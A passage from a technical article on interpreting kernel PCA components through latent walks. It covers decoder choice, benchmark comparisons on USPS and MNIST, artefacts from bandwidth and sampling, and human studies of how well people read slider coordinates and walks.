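One dimension is enough to see why. A function belongs to the Gaussian kernel's space if one can write it as $e^{-x^2/2\sigma^2}\sum_n c_n x^n$ with a finite squared norm $\sum_n c_n^2\, \sigma^{2n}\, n!$. For the function $f(x) = x$, the coefficients come from expanding $x\,e^{x^2/2\sigma^2}$, and the squared norm is

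$$\sigma^2 \sum_{n=0}^{\infty} \frac{(2n+1)!}{4^n (n!)^2} = \sigma^2\,(1 + 1.5 + 1.875 + 2.19 + \cdots).$$

The terms keep growing, so the sum is infinite. The bound then says only that the difference is at most infinity.

The paper covers the Gaussian kernel with another assumption, that the kernel is universal, meaning that functions in its space can approximate any continuous function on a bounded region as closely as one likes. This assumption justifies the decoder's formula, which depends only on the pixel functions' values at the examples. It doesn't justify the bound, because the norms of the approximations grow without limit as the approximations improve.

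For any fixed data set, replacing each $\pi_m$ with the smallest-norm function that matches it at the examples and at $\hat y$ gives a weaker bound. This norm is finite, but it depends on the data and tends to grow as the examples become denser. The affine decoder therefore has no general guarantee of staying close to the nearest input on walks with a Gaussian kernel. In the table, the two are already more than 1 apart at a first coordinate of 1.414.

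### How the decoders compared on real images

N'konzi and Klus compared the decoders on USPS, a set of 16 × 16 pixel scans of handwritten digits, using 2,000 scans for training, 1,000 for testing and 100 for choosing the penalties. They also compared them on MNIST, with its standard 60,000 training and 10,000 test scans. Exact kernel PCA on MNIST would need 3.6 billion similarities, so they approximated the kernel with 2,000 random waves, called random Fourier features. The table gives the mean squared error per pixel with a Gaussian kernel, using 50 components for USPS and 100 for MNIST.

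| Test | Regression | Affine decoder |
|---|---|---|
| USPS, no noise | 0.0031 | 0.0055 |
| USPS, noise of 0.25 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| MNIST, bandwidth 5 | 0.12 | 0.014 |
| MNIST, bandwidth 10 | 0.032 | 0.0076 |
| MNIST, bandwidth 20 | 0.0052 | 0.0063 |
| MNIST, bandwidth 40 | 0.0047 | 0.0062 |

It makes sense that regression does better on clean scans, because its outputs can follow a curved surface. The affine decoder's outputs lie in a flat surface with as many dimensions as there are components, and linear PCA finds the best such surface for the training data. So no kernel can make the affine decoder more accurate on the training data than linear PCA with the same number of components. The USPS test results are consistent with this, with an error of 0.0053 for the linear kernel and 0.0055 for the Gaussian one.

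The USPS experiment also provides little evidence about strongly nonlinear walks, because at its bandwidth of 40, kernel PCA is close to linear PCA. Even two scans that differed by 1 in each of their 256 pixels would have a similarity of 0.92.

At bandwidth 5, regression did slightly worse than returning an all-black picture for every scan. On a scale from 0 to 1, MNIST pixels have a mean of about 0.13 and a standard deviation of about 0.31, so all-black pictures would give an error of about 0.11. The new scans were probably too far from the training scans for such a narrow kernel, which made their coordinates fade as described above.

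If so, the cause may be the shared bandwidth more than regression itself. The two kernels don't have to be equal, and Bakır and colleagues used a bandwidth of 8 to find the components and 1 to map back to the input space. Gedon and colleagues, who also used a shared kernel in their comparison, acknowledge that a well-tuned regression with two different kernels might do better.

The missing constant term explains another large gap. With a linear kernel on clean USPS scans, regression had an error of 0.35. N'konzi and Klus used scikit-learn's version, which, according to its documentation, doesn't restore the mean of the data when the kernel is linear.

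The digit walk used a bandwidth of about 7. If the pixels had the same scale, this bandwidth lies between the two MNIST settings at which regression did badly. An analyst who replaced the smoother with scikit-learn's default decoder might therefore get much worse pictures and wrongly blame the component.

On the nested circles, regression placed some points from one circle on the other, and N'konzi and Klus could not fix this by tuning the penalty alone. Scikit-learn's version of the example describes the reconstruction errors as small differences. That version uses a penalty of 0.1, but the 2026 paper doesn't give its penalty, so the two accounts may describe different results. In a walk, such an error could look like a change of class even though the position stayed in its group.

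### Why a low error is not enough

These tests score a decoder at positions that come from real inputs, but a walk mostly passes through other positions. In the example with three numbers, the nearest-input search, distance matching, regression without a penalty and the affine decoder all return −1, 0 and 1 at the coordinates of the examples, so their error on the data is zero. Yet at a first coordinate of 0.354, between the examples, their outputs range from 0.26 to 0.66, and further out they differ much more.

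A decoder can reproduce its training images even when the latent coordinates are meaningless. Esser, Fleissner and Ghoshdastidar (2023) point out in *Non-Parametric Representation Learning with Kernels* that a decoder with a universal kernel can reconstruct the training data perfectly from any set of distinct latent points. One could give each face a random number as its only coordinate, fit a regression without a penalty, and get every photograph back. A walk along that coordinate would pass through the real faces in a random order, and the pictures between them would show only how the regression interpolates.

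Testing a decoder on new inputs is stricter than testing it on its training examples, because a decoder that had only memorised those examples would fail. But new inputs still test it only at positions that real data produce. Walking along a component changes one coordinate and holds the others fixed, and the test doesn't cover the resulting positions unless the data happen to include them.

Pictures with lower squared error can also look worse to people. When Bakır and colleagues removed noise from 100 USPS digits, linear PCA had by far the lowest error, 13.8 against 29.2 for their own method. Yet they judged linear PCA's pictures a failure and their own much better. Neither measure is enough for interpreting a walk, because a sharp picture may show the wrong thing, and a blurred one may have low error by being close to the right answer on average.

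### Checking a walk

A practical first step is to decode the same walk with both the smoother and the affine decoder. They make a good pair because the smoother hides the end of the data, while the affine decoder hides any bending. Adding the affine decoder takes little computing time. In N'konzi and Klus's timing test with 2,000 test scans, it was on average 160 times as fast as regression. If both sequences change in the same way, that change is unlikely to come from either decoder alone. Any differences between them show which parts of the reading depend on the decoder.

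The analyst should also put the nearest real examples beside each picture and report their distances, measured across all the retained coordinates. These examples don't depend on the decoder. When the distances keep growing and the same few examples keep appearing, the walk has left the region the data covers.

Finally, each decoded output can go back through kernel PCA to see which position it maps to. In the example with three numbers, the position at 1.414 decodes to 0.67 with the smoother and to 2 with the affine decoder. Kernel PCA maps these outputs to first coordinates of 0.59 and 0.38. No decoder could get much closer to 1.414, because no input has a first coordinate above 0.714. The walk had already passed every position an input can map to, although three of the five decoders were still producing new values.

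With real images, one can plot the coordinate of each mapped-back picture against the intended coordinate. The points should rise steadily while the walk is among the data and flatten out or turn back where it leaves them. One should also check that the other coordinates stay roughly constant, because if they drift, the picture shows a mixture of several components. Exact pre-images hardly ever exist, so a sensible standard for the match is how closely real images left out of the fit return to their own positions.

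Landing in the right place is only a minimum requirement, because ten coordinates can't determine 784 pixels. Many images share the same ten coordinates, and some of them don't look like digits.

Winant and colleagues linked the second component of the zeros and ones to orientation. If that link is right, the nearest real scans should lean further at each step, and the difference image should be positive along one slanted stroke and negative along another. If only the smoother's pictures tilt, the tilt probably comes from the averaging.

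## When does a component reflect the kernel or the sample and not the subject matter?

Even a perfect decoder would only show what is in a component, and some components have little to do with digits, faces or hearts. Their form comes from the kernel or from the particular examples in the collection.

### One line, many components

Diaconis, Goel and Holmes (2008), in *Horseshoes in Multidimensional Scaling and Local Kernel Methods*, analysed 669 votes of the 2005 US House of Representatives, using the 401 members who took part in at least 90 per cent of them. The distance $d$ between two members was roughly the share of votes on which they disagreed. The researchers replaced $d$ with $1 - e^{-d}$, which follows $d$ closely for members who vote alike but flattens out for members who don't. They then used multidimensional scaling, which places points so that their distances match a given table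 as closely as possible. Kernel PCA does the same thing in the feature space when the kernel depends only on the distance between inputs.

The plot showed two curved bands, one for each party, in a shape that statisticians call a horseshoe. Diaconis and colleagues proved that a single political difference within a party is enough to produce a band that bends through two dimensions, so the bend doesn't have to mean there are two differences.

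Suppose the members of a party differ only in how far left they stand, with evenly spaced positions $x$ between 0 and 1. Given accurate distances for all pairs, scaling would return a straight line, which has a single component. With the flattened distances, the components are approximately

$$\sin\!\big(a(x - \tfrac12)\big), \quad a\cot\tfrac a2 = -1, \qquad\text{and}\qquad \cos\!\big(a(x-\tfrac12)\big) - \tfrac2a\sin\tfrac a2, \quad \tan\tfrac a2 = \frac{a}{2+3a^2},$$

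each with the eigenvalue $1/(1+a^2)$. All the eigenvalues together add up to $\tfrac12(1 - 2/e) \approx 0.132$, which gives the shares in the last column.

| Component | Wave | $a$ | Share of the variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | sine | 3.67 | 52% |
| 2 | cosine | 6.39 | 18% |
| 3 | sine | 9.63 | 8% |
| 4 | cosine | 12.62 | 5% |

The members in this model differ in only one respect, yet nearly half the variance lies outside the first component, which runs from left to right. Component 2 has the moderates at one end and both extremes at the other, and later components rise and fall more often along the same left-right line.

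The Gaussian kernel also flattens long distances. A long line of inputs has to bend to stay within the limit of $\sqrt2$ on distances in its feature space. Each bend takes it in a new direction, which kernel PCA reports as another component. For evenly spaced points on a closed ring, the components are exact sine and cosine waves under every kernel that depends only on distance, and the kernel merely sets their variances. Park (2024), in *Physical meaning of principal component analysis for classical lattice systems*, derives a related result for linear PCA on physical systems that behave alike at every site of a regular lattice. (The curved path of the face photographs under a moving lamp has a similar shape, but there a physical model predicts the curve as well.)

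The waves also affect which members appear most extreme. The sine with $a = 3.67$ peaks at $x = 0.93$ and then falls slightly, so the members at the very end of the line don't have the largest coordinate. Diaconis and colleagues saw this in the voting data, where the political extremes sit a little inside the tips of the horseshoes.

With two parties, their model predicts that component 1 separates the parties and that components 2 and 3 each order the members of one party. The first three eigenvalues in the real data were 0.132, 0.0076 and 0.0063, which is consistent with this prediction. The resulting order also broadly agreed with the ratings that Americans for Democratic Action, a liberal pressure group, gave members based on 20 selected votes. But it separated some Republicans with the same rating. Mary Bono and Gil Gutknecht each took the liberal side three times, but never on the same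 vote, and they ranked 248th and 373rd. So the order along each curve reflects real similarity in voting, though not ideology as such, and the curve's bend adds no information about that similarity.

The components of the zeros and ones have much the same layout. One separates the digits, one varies mainly within the ones, and one varies mainly within the zeros. If the two-party model carries over, components 2 and 3 capture the main variation within each digit, and components that merely repeat earlier ones come later. That would support the slant and width readings, but Winant and colleagues did not test whether the model carries over.

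In the data set of −1, 0 and 1, component 2 is already a repeat. It holds 27 per cent of the variance, although the three numbers lie on a line. On a walk along component 2 from the mean, the smoother averages −1 and 1 in one direction and returns the example 0 in the other, so its output is 0 throughout, as is the affine decoder's.

Opposite images don't fully cancel when averaged. In a collection of 1s that differ only in slant, the smoother would return a crisp upright stroke at one end of component 2. At the other end, it would average left-leaning and right-leaning strokes into a faint cross. An analyst might well name this component "sharpness" or "thickness", although the scans don't differ in either.

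### Oscillations that no signal contains

Neuroscientists have the same problem with linear PCA. Dyer and Kording (2023), in *Why the simplest explanation isn’t always the best*, discuss a paper by Shinn on "phantom oscillations". Shinn showed that smooth signals of limited duration, shifted in time relative to each other, produce components that oscillate even when the signals don't. Dyer and Kording add that very different data sets can therefore have similar components, so it is hard to say what any one component means.

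An appendix to *Demixed principal component analysis of neural population data* (2016) explains how this happens. Take one bell-shaped signal $z(t)$ and shift it by a small time $\tau$. Then

$$z(t + \tau) \approx z(t) + \tau z'(t) + \tfrac12\tau^2 z''(t).$$

The shifted copies differ from the original mostly by a multiple of its slope $z'$, which is positive on one side of the peak and negative on the other. For larger shifts, the curvature $z''$, which changes sign twice, also contributes to the difference. In recordings from a memory task, the second and third components closely resembled the first and second derivatives of the leading one. The appendix attributes this to slight differences in when neurons from different recording sessions began to respond.

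Heartbeat recordings have this problem too. If an R wave is a bell-shaped spike 26 milliseconds wide at half its height, shifting it by one reading (2.8 milliseconds) changes the recording by the same squared distance as making the spike 18 per cent taller. Lining up the beats by their R waves keeps such errors small for the spike but leaves the T waves misaligned, because their delay varies with heart rate. That delay is a single real property of the heart, but it could be spread across several components that look like separate changes of shape.

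### What the bandwidth does

The bandwidth determines how strongly a line of inputs bends in the feature space. The table shows its effect on −1, 0 and 1.

| Bandwidth $\sigma$ | Similarity at distance 1 | Variance on component 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7.05 | 0.99 | 0.5% |
| 2.18 | 0.90 | 5% |
| 0.85 | 0.50 | 27% |
| 0.47 | 0.10 | 46% |

The inputs are the same in every row, so the kernel alone accounts for the rise from almost nothing to almost half.

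With a wide kernel, $k(x,y) \approx 1 - \lVert x-y\rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2$. Centring the kernel matrix removes the constant and the parts of the squared distance that depend on only one input. This leaves the inner product of the centred inputs divided by $\sigma^2$, which gives linear PCA. The terms left out of the approximation produce the extra components. *Gaussian Process Regression in the Flat Limit* (2022) reports that, as the kernel widens, successive groups of eigenvalues scale as $1$, $1/\sigma^2$, $1/\sigma^4$, $1/\sigma^6$, .... Centring removes the first group, so for the three numbers, component 1 scales as $1/\sigma^2$ and component 2 as $1/\sigma^4$. Doubling an already wide bandwidth therefore cuts the share of component 2 to about a quarter.

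Alvarez (2026), in *Data eccentricity, asymptotics of Gaussian RBF reproducing kernel Hilbert space*, measures the bandwidth $\sigma$ in units of the median distance between examples and defines $\rho$ as the largest distance divided by the median. He proves that, as the kernel widens, the eigenvalues and components approach those of linear PCA, with a difference of order $(\rho/\sigma)^2$, provided that no two linear components have exactly equal variance. In his tests on 30 data sets, $\rho$ ranged from 1.15 to 1,806, and the final approach to linear PCA began at a bandwidth of roughly $\rho$. This rule worked best for the leading component, where $\rho$ explained 92 per cent of the variation between data sets in the bandwidth at which the final approach began. For the first five components together, it explained 47 per cent, and they generally needed wider kernels.

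If the median distance between two scans were 10, the digit walk's bandwidth would be about 0.7 in Alvarez's units. Since $\rho$ is never below 1, the kernel would probably be too narrow for kernel PCA to behave like linear PCA. Winant and colleagues report one bandwidth for each collection and no distances, so readers can't tell how much the components depend on the choice of bandwidth.

As the kernel becomes very narrow, the kernel matrix approaches the identity, and the nonzero eigenvalues of the centred matrix all approach 1. In the limit, any set of perpendicular directions solves the eigenvalue problem equally well, so the components are arbitrary. In practice, small remaining similarities between scans determine the components. These similarities are largest between near-duplicates, so the leading component may describe a handful of almost identical scans.

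### Components that trade places

Arbitrary components can also occur at a sensible bandwidth. If two components have exactly the same variance, so does every direction between them, and nothing in the data favours one pair of axes over another. If the variances are merely close, the sample decides. Suppose two components have variances $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ in an unlimited supply of data, and a particular sample adds a small chance covariance $e$ between them. The components of that sample then lie at an angle $\theta$ to the original ones, where

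$$\tan 2\theta = \frac{2e}{\lambda_1 - \lambda_2}.$$

A covariance between components 2 and 3 of only half the gap between their variances rotates them by 22.5 degrees. If component 2 had represented slant and component 3 width, each would now represent some of both.

Climate scientists use North's rule of thumb, which treats two components as distinct only if the gap between their variances is larger than the sampling error. For a component with variance $\lambda$, estimated from $N$ independent examples, that error is about $\lambda\sqrt{2/N}$. The error is about 3 per cent of the variance for the 2,000 digits, 5 per cent for the 785 heartbeats and 12 per cent for the 130 photographs of two people. Beats from the same patient aren't independent, and neither are photographs of the same face, so the real errors are larger. Winant and colleagues don't report the component variances needed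 to apply the rule.

Shields, DeSantis and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges and alternatives to empirical orthogonal functions for earth system data*, show how often this happens with linear PCA. The second and third components of winter air pressure over the North Atlantic, which both have established names, account for 14.9 and 11.5 per cent of the variance. In two runs of the same climate model, started from slightly different conditions, these patterns came out in opposite order. For a pair in the southern hemisphere that was closer in variance, the share of runs with the order reversed ranged from 0 to 93 per cent across 17 sets of simulations.

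They also recomputed the North Atlantic components for sixteen overlapping 100-year windows in each of three simulations, and compared every pair of windows. The first pattern was stable, with 88 to 100 per cent of the correlations above 0.8, depending on the simulation. For the third pattern, only 30 to 44 per cent were above 0.8. Some of that drift may be real, since the simulated climate was changing, but it is a reason for caution about naming a third or fourth component from a single sample.

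Signs carry no meaning in any sample, so one has to match them before comparing samples, or identical components will look like opposites.

### The unusual zeros

Winant and colleagues also used kernel PCA to look for unusual digits, but the kernel could also explain the pattern they interpreted. They took 1,000 zeros from MNIST and scored each one by its reconstruction error, the squared distance in feature space between its mapped position and the nearest point that the retained components can represent. They marked the 20 per cent with the largest errors as novel. In the scatter plot of the first two components, the novel zeros clustered in the middle.

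To find out why, they generated two rows of pictures through the plot. Along component 1, a thin round zero turned into a more closed one. They concluded that most zeros are either thin and wide or thick and narrow, and that the rare zeros that are thick and wide or very thin and narrow lie in the middle. Component 2 seemed to rotate the digit, so they suggested that the novel zeros have a less obvious orientation. They warn that the plot shows two components, whereas the novelty score uses 20.

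The rival explanation relies on centring, not on widths or strokes. Centring subtracts the mean from an input's similarities before computing its coordinates $z_j(x)$ from them, so adding the same number to every similarity doesn't change the coordinates. Inputs that are equally similar to all the examples therefore land on the same point, whatever that similarity is. In the earlier collection of two zeros and a one, for example, an image with no similarity to any of the three has the coordinates −0.18 and 0, the same as the fourth image, which had a similarity of 0.5 to each.

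A scan that looks like none of the others has small similarities throughout, so it must land near this point, whatever it looks like. The point coincides with the centre of the plot if all the examples have the same average similarity to the collection. Otherwise it lies somewhat towards the examples with lower average similarity, as −0.18 lies towards the lone one. (A scan in the collection also has a similarity of 1 to itself, but among 1,000 scans this hardly moves it on the leading components.)

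The same scan also gets a high novelty score. Write $m(x)$ for its mean similarity to the examples and $M$ for the mean of the whole kernel matrix. The reconstruction error is

$$1 - 2m(x) + M - \sum_j z_j(x)^2 .$$

A low $m(x)$ and small coordinates both raise the error. In the collection of three, the image with similarities of 0.5 has an error of 0.52, and the image with similarities of 0 has an error of 1.52. The Gaussian kernel therefore gives any outsider a position in the middle and a high error, even if the outsider is a badly handwritten zero with a gap, a stray mark or a strange slant. Its similarities don't have to be 0, only lower and more even than those of an ordinary handwritten zero.

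The generated pictures can't show whether the 200 novel zeros have anything in common, because those zeros barely contribute to them. The smoother selects the examples with the largest inner products with the chosen position, and the novel zeros have small inner products with every position because their coordinates on all the retained components are small. So the pictures in the middle of the row are mostly averages of ordinary zeros from further out, and they might show zeros of intermediate width and thickness even if the novel ones had nothing in common.

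Both explanations could be partly right, since a thick, wide zero is itself unlike most others. Three tests would help to separate them:

- Measure the width and stroke thickness of all 1,000 real scans. If Winant and colleagues are right, the novel ones should have the rare combinations. If they are simply outsiders, they should be unusual in many different ways.
- Project some fives and sevens onto the same components. The rival explanation predicts that they also land near the middle, even though they aren't zeros of any width.
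- Repeat the analysis with a much wider kernel. In linear PCA, an input that is extreme along a component lies far out on it, so at least some outsiders should move away from the middle. A thick, wide zero should stay between the two common types on component 1.

### What survives the bending

Even when single components mislead, the plot as a whole can still reflect the subject matter. *Statistical exploration of the Manifold Hypothesis* (Whiteley, Gray and Rubin-Delanchy, 2025) shows this for linear PCA. In its model, each example has a hidden value, such as a camera angle, and each of the example's $p$ measurements is a random function of that value plus noise. Under certain conditions, the PCA coordinates of $n$ examples approach a curved copy of the space of hidden values, with an error of order $1/\sqrt n + \sqrt{n/p}$.

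The result holds only up to a rotation or reflection of all the coordinates together, so it supports statements about the shape of the whole cloud but not about what component 2 means by itself. It also requires the random functions to be independent and the measurements to far outnumber the examples. The digit data has 2,000 examples but only 784 pixels in each, and neighbouring pixels are far from independent.

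The curved copy keeps some properties of the hidden space. If different hidden values can be told apart using the measurements, the copy has the same number of separate pieces and loops as the hidden space. If the average correlation between measurements at nearby values also depends only on the distance between those values, path lengths along the copy match the original ones up to a constant factor. Whiteley and colleagues tested this with 4,000 points on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. Plots of the first nine components, three at a time, looked nothing like a doughnut, but shortest paths from neighbour to neighbour had the right lengths, up to the predicted factor of $\sqrt2$. They advise against interpreting the global shape in such plots.

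This is a problem for walks because they follow the axes. Whiteley and colleagues also analysed 72 photographs of a car, taken every 5 degrees around it, which form a bent loop in the first three components. A walk along one component would cut across the loop and move away from the photographs, while a path from each photograph to its neighbour would go round the car. Winant and colleagues mention a similar idea for future work, which is to follow curves through dense regions instead of straight lines.

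### Checks for artefacts

The easiest check is to repeat the analysis at several bandwidths. As the kernel widens, components that linear PCA also finds should stabilize, whereas those that come from bending lose variance quickly. Losing variance doesn't prove that a component is worthless, because the component that separates the two nested circles also loses variance with a wide kernel, and the circles are real. A component that appears at one bandwidth but not at half or double that value is harder to defend.

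To test whether components are stable across subsamples, one can fit kernel PCA separately to two halves of the collection, compute the coordinates of the same held-out inputs from each fit, and correlate them, ignoring sign. If component 2 from one half correlates with both components 2 and 3 from the other, only the plane those two span is stable, and neither should be named individually. With heartbeats, no patient should appear in both halves, because a component that describes one patient would otherwise pass the test.

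Detecting components that repeat an earlier one requires a different test. *Parsimonious Representation of Nonlinear Dynamical Systems Through Manifold Learning* (Dsilva, Talmon and colleagues, 2015) develops one for diffusion maps, a relative of kernel PCA that rescales the rows of a Gaussian kernel matrix so that each sums to 1. Its example is a flat rectangular strip, whose components are products of cosine waves along the length and the width. If the strip is between three and four times as long as it is wide, components 2 and 3 vary only along the length, as component 1 does. The width first appears in component 4, so someone who looked at only the first three would conclude that the strip was a line.

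The test predicts each component from all the earlier ones. For every example $i$, it fits a linear function to the other examples, giving most weight to those with similar earlier coordinates, and uses this function to predict the coordinate $\phi_k(i)$. The error over all examples is

$$r_k = \sqrt{\frac{\sum_i \left(\phi_k(i) - \hat\phi_k(i)\right)^2}{\sum_i \phi_k(i)^2}} .$$

A value near 0 means component $k$ adds no new direction, and a large value means it does. *Double Diffusion Maps and their Latent Harmonics for Scientific Computations* (2022) uses this value to check visual inspection, in an example where components 2 and 3 again repeat component 1. *On Learning what to Learn* (2024) uses it because a cut-off on the eigenvalues alone can keep components that repeat earlier ones.

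Anyone could run this test on the digits, faces or heartbeats, and it needs no decoder. But a low $r_k$ means only that the component is predictable. With a wide kernel, the first two components of the nested circles are the horizontal and vertical coordinates, which together determine the distance from the centre. The test would therefore mark the component that separates the circles as a repeat, even though it is the one an analyst would want.

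Artificial data with known structure help with such cases. For example, one can tilt a single handwritten 1 in small steps from left to right and run kernel PCA on the copies with the same bandwidth as before. Only the slant varies, so every component after the first reflects only how the kernel represents slant. If a later component of the real digits gives a similar sequence of pictures, calling it thickness requires better evidence. For heartbeats, one could shift a single beat by a few readings in either direction. To see what chance alone produces, one can shuffle each pixel's values among the images, independently of the other pixels. This keeps each pixel's brightness distribution but destroys every relation between pixels, so the components of the shuffled images don't reflect any subject matter.

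## Can people read a walk correctly, and how can a reading be tested?

Winant and colleagues gave the names "slant", "width" and "brightness" to rows of generated pictures. Each name is a guess about much more than its row shows, because it also applies to other starting examples and to scans that nobody has looked at. According to *SCALEX* (2025), researchers who use PCA to find directions in image generators also rely on manual inspection to give each direction a meaning.

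### Sliders and guesses

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, tested whether people understand latent coordinates by having them use the coordinates. Participants see a target picture and a second picture, which they try to match to the target by moving sliders, one for each coordinate. Someone who knows what each slider does can match the target almost directly, while someone who doesn't has to try one slider after another.

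The baseline task was closer to reading a walk. Participants saw a picture and had to say whether one hidden coordinate was low, medium or high. As a guide, some had walks along that coordinate, with seven pictures from each of five random starting points, and others had groups of example pictures for each level. Guessing would be right a third of the time.

Two of the datasets were artificial, with five known factors each. The dSprites images show a white shape that varies in type, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position. The Sinelines are curves of the form

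$$x_t = z_1 t + z_2 + z_3 \sin(z_4 t + z_5),$$

which vary in slope, height, amplitude, frequency and phase. Because the factors were known, Ross and colleagues could build a model whose sliders controlled exactly those factors. They compared it with an ordinary autoencoder and a variational autoencoder, which had to find five coordinates of their own. Each combination of dataset and task had 15 online participants, 90 in all, and every participant worked with all three models.

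| Measure | Autoencoder | Variational autoencoder | True factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites, targets matched with sliders | 15% | 51% | 75% |
| Sinelines, targets matched with sliders | 34% | 63% | 83% |
| dSprites, correct guesses from walks | 56% | 73% | 60% |
| dSprites, correct guesses from groups | 61% | 76% | 75% |
| Sinelines, correct guesses from groups | 81% | 67% | 65% |

With sliders, people did far better on the true factors than on the autoencoder's coordinates. This gap remained significant after a strict correction for the study's 435 statistical tests, but none of the differences in guessing did. On the Sinelines, people guessed best with the autoencoder, although its coordinates matched the true factors worst.

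Participants' impressions were no more informative. Those who saw dSprites walks rated how much sense each coordinate made from 1 to 5, and the ratings averaged 3.4 for the autoencoder, 3.6 for the variational autoencoder and 3.4 for the true factors. A viewer's feeling that a walk makes sense is therefore poor evidence that the coordinate stands for anything.

Ross and colleagues also had three people think aloud during a pilot study. In the guessing task, they mostly matched pictures by eye without working out what the coordinate did. This was easy for the autoencoder on Sinelines, because its "high" examples looked much alike, and so did its "low" ones. Some true factors were hard to guess because their "high" and "low" examples resembled each other. High and low rotation, for example, were nearly indistinguishable, because a shape turned almost a full circle looks like one that hasn't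 turned at all.

The layout of a walk also affected how well people read it. Online participants judged vertical position almost perfectly from a horizontal row of pictures, but they struggled with horizontal position, where the shape moved in the same direction as the row. A late T wave in a row of heartbeats could be just as hard to notice. Drawing each generated beat over the starting beat, as Winant and colleagues did, should help.

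### Why one coordinate at a time is not enough

The formula for the Sinelines shows what a single walk can hide. If the amplitude $z_3$ is zero, changing the frequency $z_4$ has no effect on the curve, so a viewer would conclude that the frequency coordinate does nothing. Starting from a large amplitude, the same coordinate visibly squeezes the waves together. The mixed derivative

$$\frac{\partial^2 x_t}{\partial z_3\, \partial z_4} = t\cos(z_4 t + z_5)$$

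measures this interaction. Wherever it isn't zero, the effect of one coordinate depends on the value of the other, and no single walk can reveal that.

In kernel PCA, the decoder determines whether the coordinates interact in this way. They don't interact when the decoder is affine, so one walk per component is enough. The kernel smoother makes them interact, which is why the walks through the numbers −1, 0 and 1 differed between starting points.

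Showing every interaction isn't practical, because ten components form 45 pairs, and a five-by-five grid for each pair would take 1,125 pictures. Sliders let people explore the combinations that interest them. Winant and colleagues' Matlab tool already lets the user set a value for each component, so researchers could run the slider task on it with few changes. But they should compare the final coordinates as well as the pictures, because the smoother can produce the same picture at very different positions.

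### Do people choose the same names?

Nobody knows the true factors for handwritten digits, so Ross and colleagues looked at the labels people chose. Ten students thought aloud while using sliders on three MNIST models and could write a label beside each slider. Five of the students used models with five continuous coordinates.

On the ordinary autoencoder, no coordinate received more than one name from these five students. Their names were most consistent for a variational autoencoder trained with the digits' labels, which had a separate control for the digit. All five named one of its continuous coordinates, calling it "ccw", "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". In a similar model trained without labels, students called one coordinate "thickness", "0-1", "closedness" and "2-0". All four names could reasonably describe a zero closing up into a one, but they imply different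 changes in other digits.

The order was similar in a larger online study with 105 people. Participants matched 38 per cent of the targets with the five-coordinate autoencoder and 73 per cent with the model trained on labels. The true gap may be wider, because the analysis left out anyone who matched no target. That rule and other exclusions removed far more people who used the hardest model than people who used the easiest.

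All of these models were neural networks, mostly autoencoders, so the percentages don't apply to kernel PCA. The method still carries over, along with the warning that people can match pictures and feel confident without understanding a coordinate. The best names also came from a model trained with the digits' labels, which kernel PCA doesn't use.

In *GANSlider* (Dang, Mecke and Buschek, 2022), a study closer to the present case, 138 people used sliders for principal components. The components came from linear PCA on the internal vectors of StyleGAN2, a network that generates photographs of faces. In half the tasks, each slider had a strip of five preview pictures, which is a short walk. The strips reduced the number of slider movements by an estimated 17 per cent, but did not significantly improve accuracy, speed or people's ratings of how interpretable the sliders were. Each additional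 slider lowered the odds of a higher interpretability rating by 34 per cent. Dang and colleagues recommend showing at most three to five sliders at a time, whereas the digit walk has ten components and the face walks have 20.

In *LatentGandr* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), 15 students recreated pictures of wild animals using sliders that controlled eight principal components. They used components of the whole latent space and components of small neighbourhoods within it, and found both slightly opaque. Several said the sliders were harder to interpret when they changed more than one feature. A few found the lower sliders, which controlled components with less variance, harder than the upper ones.

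People seem to accept a proposed name more easily than they come up with the same name independently. In *Sampling Reveals Style* (2026), a study of writing style in language models, annotators first described in their own words how the style of a text might vary, and their descriptions agreed 47.2 per cent of the time. When they rated axes of style found by a program, 75.6 per cent of the ratings were "mostly accurate" or "highly accurate". The two figures measure different things, but the contrast is a reason not to test a reading by showing people a proposed name and asking whether it fits.

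Kernel PCA on pixels mostly finds visual properties, which may be especially hard for people to agree on. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026), online raters looked at the 64 images with the highest values on a model's dimension and decided whether the images shared a concept, a visual property, both or neither. When raters disagreed about a visual dimension, the most common alternative answer was "neither", at 43 per cent.

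### What the data alone cannot decide

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that the factors behind unlabelled data can't be identified without further assumptions, which limits even a perfect viewer.

For example, suppose the slant $s$ and width $w$ of handwritten zeros are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Define two other factors,

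$$a = \frac{s + w}{\sqrt2}, \qquad b = \frac{s - w}{\sqrt2}.$$

The variables $a$ and $b$ are also independent and standard normal. A program that samples $a$ and $b$, computes $s$ and $w$ from them, and draws a zero would produce the same collection of images, with the same frequencies, as a program that samples $s$ and $w$ directly. A method that uses only the images can't determine which pair the writer varied, so its output can't be disentangled with respect to both pairs.

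The theorem extends this to two or more independent factors whose distributions have densities. One can transform each factor so that it follows a normal distribution, rotate the factors together, and then reverse the first transformation. The new factors have the same joint distribution as the old ones, but each new factor depends on all the old ones.

Kernel PCA usually returns definite components, but they match slant and width only by coincidence. *Overlooked Implications of the Reconstruction Loss for VAE Disentanglement* (2022) argues that variational autoencoders disentangle some datasets because the distances between images happen to correlate with the factors that researchers chose. The Gaussian kernel uses only the distances between images, so kernel PCA needs the same correlation to recover slant and width.

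Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The choice among six training methods explained 37 per cent of the variance in disentanglement scores, and method and penalty strength together explained 59 per cent. The random seed accounted for the rest. They found no label-free measure, including reconstruction error, that reliably identified the good models. Kernel PCA needs no random seed, but the analyst still has to choose a bandwidth, and reconstruction error may be just as unreliable for choosing it.

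The replies to this result add assumptions. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that the theorem concerns arbitrary datasets, whereas real data may have structure that favours the true factors. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Variational Disentangled Representation Learning* (2019) explains that variational autoencoders tend to behave like PCA near each example, so different coordinates change the image in perpendicular directions. *Disentanglement as Identifiable Pushforward Factorisation* (2024) turns this into exact conditions on the decoder's derivatives. A review, *Towards Interpretable Deep Generative Models via Causal Representation Learning* (2025), describes other options, such as assuming that each factor affects only a few measurements.

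Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, don't even require the factors to be independent. If $f$ turns factors into images, their main condition is that different factors change the image in perpendicular directions at every point,

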